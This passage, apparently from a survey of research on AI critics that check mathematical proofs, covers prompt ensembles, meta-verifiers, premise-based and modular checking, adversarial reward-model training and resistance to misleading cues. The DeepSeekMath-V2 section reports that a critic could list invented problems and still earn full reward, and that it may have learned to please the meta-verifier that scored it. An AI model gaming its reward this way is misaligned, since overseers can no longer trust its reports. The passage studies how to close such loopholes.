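About half or more of the stronger critics' apparent false alarms pointed to serious errors that the human graders had missed. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless. The review was one-sided, because the researchers concentrated on cases where a corrected label would favour their method, and they could see the critic's objection as they read. Still, the difference between the models is too large for that to explain.

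Naik and colleagues use many different prompts instead of repeating one, and require several objections. They had noticed that some small critics repeated the proof's flawed reasoning and approved it, while others filled a gap in the proof with their own argument without reporting the gap. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, searched for prompts that would counter both problems and found twelve that together led gpt-oss-120b to name the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, the model did so in 108.

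One of the twelve makes good use of the second habit by having the critic repair the proof, then reject it if the repair took substantial work.

Used separately, these prompts rejected too many correct proofs, up to 37.3% in some cases. A second search therefore looked for a combination that was accurate on both correct and incorrect proofs. The resulting critic makes twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts that check, for example, whether each theorem applies. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it and rejects it otherwise.

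On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored there. On another set of proofs, the small model matched them with this method. Misses and false alarms both fell, as expected from the two-objection rule in the example. The share of proofs that got the same verdict three times in a row also rose, from 76.8% to 92.0%. This consistency is useful, but a repeated verdict can still be wrong, and the rise is partly due to a count of twelve votes varying less than a single vote.

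### Checking the critic's objections

Another way to limit false alarms is to check each objection before acting on it, as Sun's proof-checking agent does. Suppose that in the four-reading example a second model confirms 90% of the real objections and 30% of the false ones. If one confirmed objection is enough to reject a solution, the critic still catches 91% of errors, and the share of sound solutions it rejects drops from 34% to 11%.

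Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built such a check into training. Their critic lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. At first, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the experts' score. Because this reward depended only on the scores, the critic could list a nonexistent problem in a flawed proof, miss the real one and still get full reward if its score matched the experts'.

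To close it, they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the critic's reports. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

so an invented problem now lowers the reward even when the score is right.

The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Shao and colleagues don't give separate miss and false alarm rates, but the unchanged accuracy suggests that the gain was in grounded detection. This is to be expected, because the original reward already penalised the critic for calling a correct proof flawed. The 0.96 should be treated with some caution because the meta-verifier that produced it had also supplied part of the training reward, so the critic may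 partly have learned to write what this meta-verifier scores highly.

Shao and colleagues also used the check to label new proofs for training. The critic reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews each report of a problem several times. A proof gets a low label only if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, and a perfect label only if no valid problem is found. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

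The finished model's proofs of the competition problems it fully solved passed all 64 readings by its critic. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a sound proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries, so the critic must rarely have objected to these proofs. But the system revised its proofs until one passed, which selects for proofs the critic accepts, so the result is weak evidence of how often the critic raises false alarms on other sound proofs.

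Checking reviews can help even without a specially trained meta-verifier. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary model criticise and revise its own reviews to produce step labels for training process reward models. They compared several ways of producing labels by how well the resulting models found the first wrong step in a solution. Revising the reviews worked better than using a single unrevised review, but it didn't reliably add anything to a vote of 16 reviews. The score is an F1 that balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

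| How the training labels were made | Model that gives only verdicts | Model that also gives reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote of 16 reviews on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then self-criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 reviews on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One review with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step worked best, matching the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for single reviews. Majority votes did little for the critics in Huang and colleagues' tests. Perhaps single reviews here made many scattered mistakes, which a vote can remove, whereas Olympiad critics mostly miss the same errors. The reference answer helped less than voting because it drew reviewers' attention to the outcome. They tended to approve flawed steps that led to the reference answer and to reject sound steps in solutions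 that ended wrongly.

### Showing only the premises

Much of a long solution is irrelevant to the step a critic is checking. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) removed the irrelevant text in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. A model first lists each step's premises, which are the earlier steps it relies on. The model then checks the step's calculations in isolation and whether the step follows from its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every valid step that rests on a wrong one.

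The table shows the average share of steps that each model labelled correctly on competition problems, first when given the whole solution so far and then when given only the premises. These are older models without special reasoning training.

| Critic | Naturally flawed solutions | Solutions with a planted error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% → 70% | 68% → 77% | 99% → 92% |
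| Qwen2.5-72B | 53% → 70% | 68% → 80% | 100% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% → 71% | 73% → 79% | 96% → 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 52% | 60% → 60% | 91% → 51% |

The models did better on flawed solutions and worse on correct ones. GPT-4o's false alarm rate per step rose from 1.4% to 8.2%. If the false alarms were independent, the share of sound ten-step solutions containing at least one would rise from 13% to 57%. On easier, grade-school problems the method did better, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose on flawed and correct solutions alike. (The planted errors were again easier than natural ones, even though the researchers had adjusted the later steps to fit them.)

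The gain on flawed solutions also overstates how many new errors the method finds. On naturally flawed grade-school solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a critic rose from 48% to 55% for steps with an error of their own. For steps that were valid but built on an earlier error, it rose from 13% to 45%. The program that follows the links identifies many of these later steps. That helps someone repairing a solution, but it doesn't help a critic that missed the original error.

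### Splitting a proof into modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) take the idea further by rewriting the proof before checking it. A model divides the proof into modules, each containing a list of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary language. The rewritten proof also records which modules use which results, and circular dependencies are not allowed.

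The critic then checks one module at a time. It treats the results the module uses as correct, but it must check that their conditions hold. A separate model, the calibrator, collects the objections and selects the ones that matter, based on how strict the user wants to be.

One of their examples shows why this can expose a subtle error. An early lemma in an Olympiad proof establishes that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$ for any nonzero $d$. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two are easy to confuse in a long proof, but once the module includes its full premise, the reader can compare that premise directly with the step that depends on it.

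Barkallah and colleagues compared the modular method with direct checking, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. They pooled up to eight runs of each method and counted an objection from any run. On the natural errors in *Hard2Verify*, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms per proof. On 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found more of the errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Nobody had searched the papers for further errors, so some of the unmatched objections may be right, and their count is an upper limit on false alarms.

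These results are the best evidence here that changing how a proof is presented can improve the critic's judgement, not just make it stricter. But if the model fills a gap while rewriting without marking the change, the critic will approve the proof even though the original is incomplete. If the model drops a justification, the critic will object to a gap that the original didn't have. An optional stage compares the two versions and corrects differences, but it also relies on a model, so it can make mistakes too.

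Explicit premises might also prevent some false alarms on correct but unusual steps, since they can include the convention a module uses. None of the benchmarks tests this separately.

### Training against an opponent

Critics can also learn from errors made to fool them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against each other. One copy, the generator, tries to turn a correct step from a reference solution into a convincing wrong one. The other, a process reward model, labels steps as correct or incorrect.

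| Generator's step | Reward model's label | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only when a wrong step gets past the reward model. The reward model is penalized equally for false alarms and misses, so it can't score well by rejecting everything. Half of its training examples are unaltered reference steps. The rest are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it still catches the kinds of errors that earlier versions made.

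The errors became subtler during training. In one problem, someone rolls a die whose faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. Early on, the generator simply miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly, with chances of 2/6 and 1/6 of rolling a 2, and then took their plain average, 1/4. The first case happens only a third of the time, so the right answer is

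$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac26+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac29 .$$

Juneja and colleagues mostly measured the effect indirectly, by using the reward model to guide other models as they solved problems. They report that accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average than with the best earlier reward model, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of exam problems unlike the training data. Plain averages over the four solvers in their results table give smaller gains, about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest gain in the table, about 5.2 points, is on OlympiadBench, which was also outside the training data.

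The reward model guides the solver better, which suggests that it recognises errors it hasn't seen before, but the solver's accuracy doesn't show whether the reward model missed fewer errors or raised fewer false alarms. On a sample of human-labelled steps from PRM800K, the reward model had the highest precision and recall of the methods compared, which suggests that it did both.

#### How the training labels treat unusual steps

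The rewards depend on an automatic oracle that determines whether the generator's step is really wrong by comparing it with the reference. The step must be between half and twice as long as the reference and have a similar meaning, and the edit distance between them must be at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further tests compare the algebra, numbers and units, and check whether any theorem's conditions fail.

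A sound step that uses a different method would rarely resemble the reference closely enough to reach those tests, so the oracle would rarely mislabel it. But the reward model is also barely trained to accept such steps, because the correct steps it sees come from reference solutions.

Close variants are more likely to be mislabeled. Suppose the reference step is $x-7=0$ and the generator writes the equivalent $2x-14=0$. The algebra test subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. If applied literally, it would get $x-7$ and treat the steps as different. If the other tests didn't correct this, the generator would gain a point and the reward model would lose one when the reward model accepted the correct step. Training would then teach the reward model to reject correct steps. The reported results don't separate out correct steps that differ from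 the reference, so the size of this risk is unknown.

One of the paper's successful examples is similarly ambiguous. A solver evaluates $\frac{x^5-1}{x-1}$ at $x=1$ by cancelling the factor $x-1$, and gets 5. The reward model flags the cancellation because it divides by zero. That is right if the question is read literally, since the expression has no value at $x=1$. But the paper treats 5 as the correct answer, which makes sense only if the question asks for the limit, and cancelling is a standard step in finding a limit.

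The model still missed errors where a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. One solver applied the alternating series test to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n},$$

although the signs come in runs and don't alternate from term to term. The run from $n=m^2$ to $(m+1)^2-1$ has $2m+1$ terms of size about $1/m$, so every run adds up to about 2 and the series diverges. The reward model accepted the solver's argument that it converges. The paper's own comment, that the series converges conditionally, is also wrong. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to invent errors of this kind, which would leave the reward model without practice at catching them.

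### Making misleading cues useless

Training can also target judges' tendency to be misled by claims about what experts or most people think. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "90% of people choose B" to multiple-choice questions and trained small models on them by reinforcement learning. Half of the statements supported the right answer and half a wrong one, so following them gave the models no advantage. The models earned extra reward for resisting a false claim, but none for agreeing with a true one.

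The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on subjects it hadn't trained on, when the cue supported the wrong answer. The last column shows how many points lower this accuracy was than with no cue.

| Cue | Accuracy before → after training | Cost of the cue before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% → 84.4% | |
| Majority claim | 70.1% → 83.3% | 6.9 → 1.1 |
| Expert claim | 73.1% → 75.6% | 3.9 → 8.8 |
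| Irrelevant text | 45.9% → 85.0% | 31.1 → −0.6 |

Training used only majority claims as a cue, but it nearly removed the effect of both majority claims and irrelevant text. About half of the 13-point accuracy gain under majority claims came from a general improvement in accuracy. Under expert claims, accuracy rose slightly, but by less than it did without a cue, so the expert's false claim lowered accuracy more after training than before. With 432 test questions, that increase could be due to chance. Training also did not reduce a preference for the first option. When the right answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

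The training data had to balance true and false claims. Training only on false majority claims raised the share of answers that stayed the same despite a false claim from 63.6% to 84.2%. But it lowered the share that stayed the same with a true claim from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to go against the majority. The worked examples in the 2025 study of judging bias carried the same risk.

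These tests did not measure how often critics miss wrong steps in a solution or flag sound ones. To train a critic in the same way, researchers could add words such as "clearly" equally often to sound and wrong steps, so that confident wording would no longer help the critic predict a step's label.
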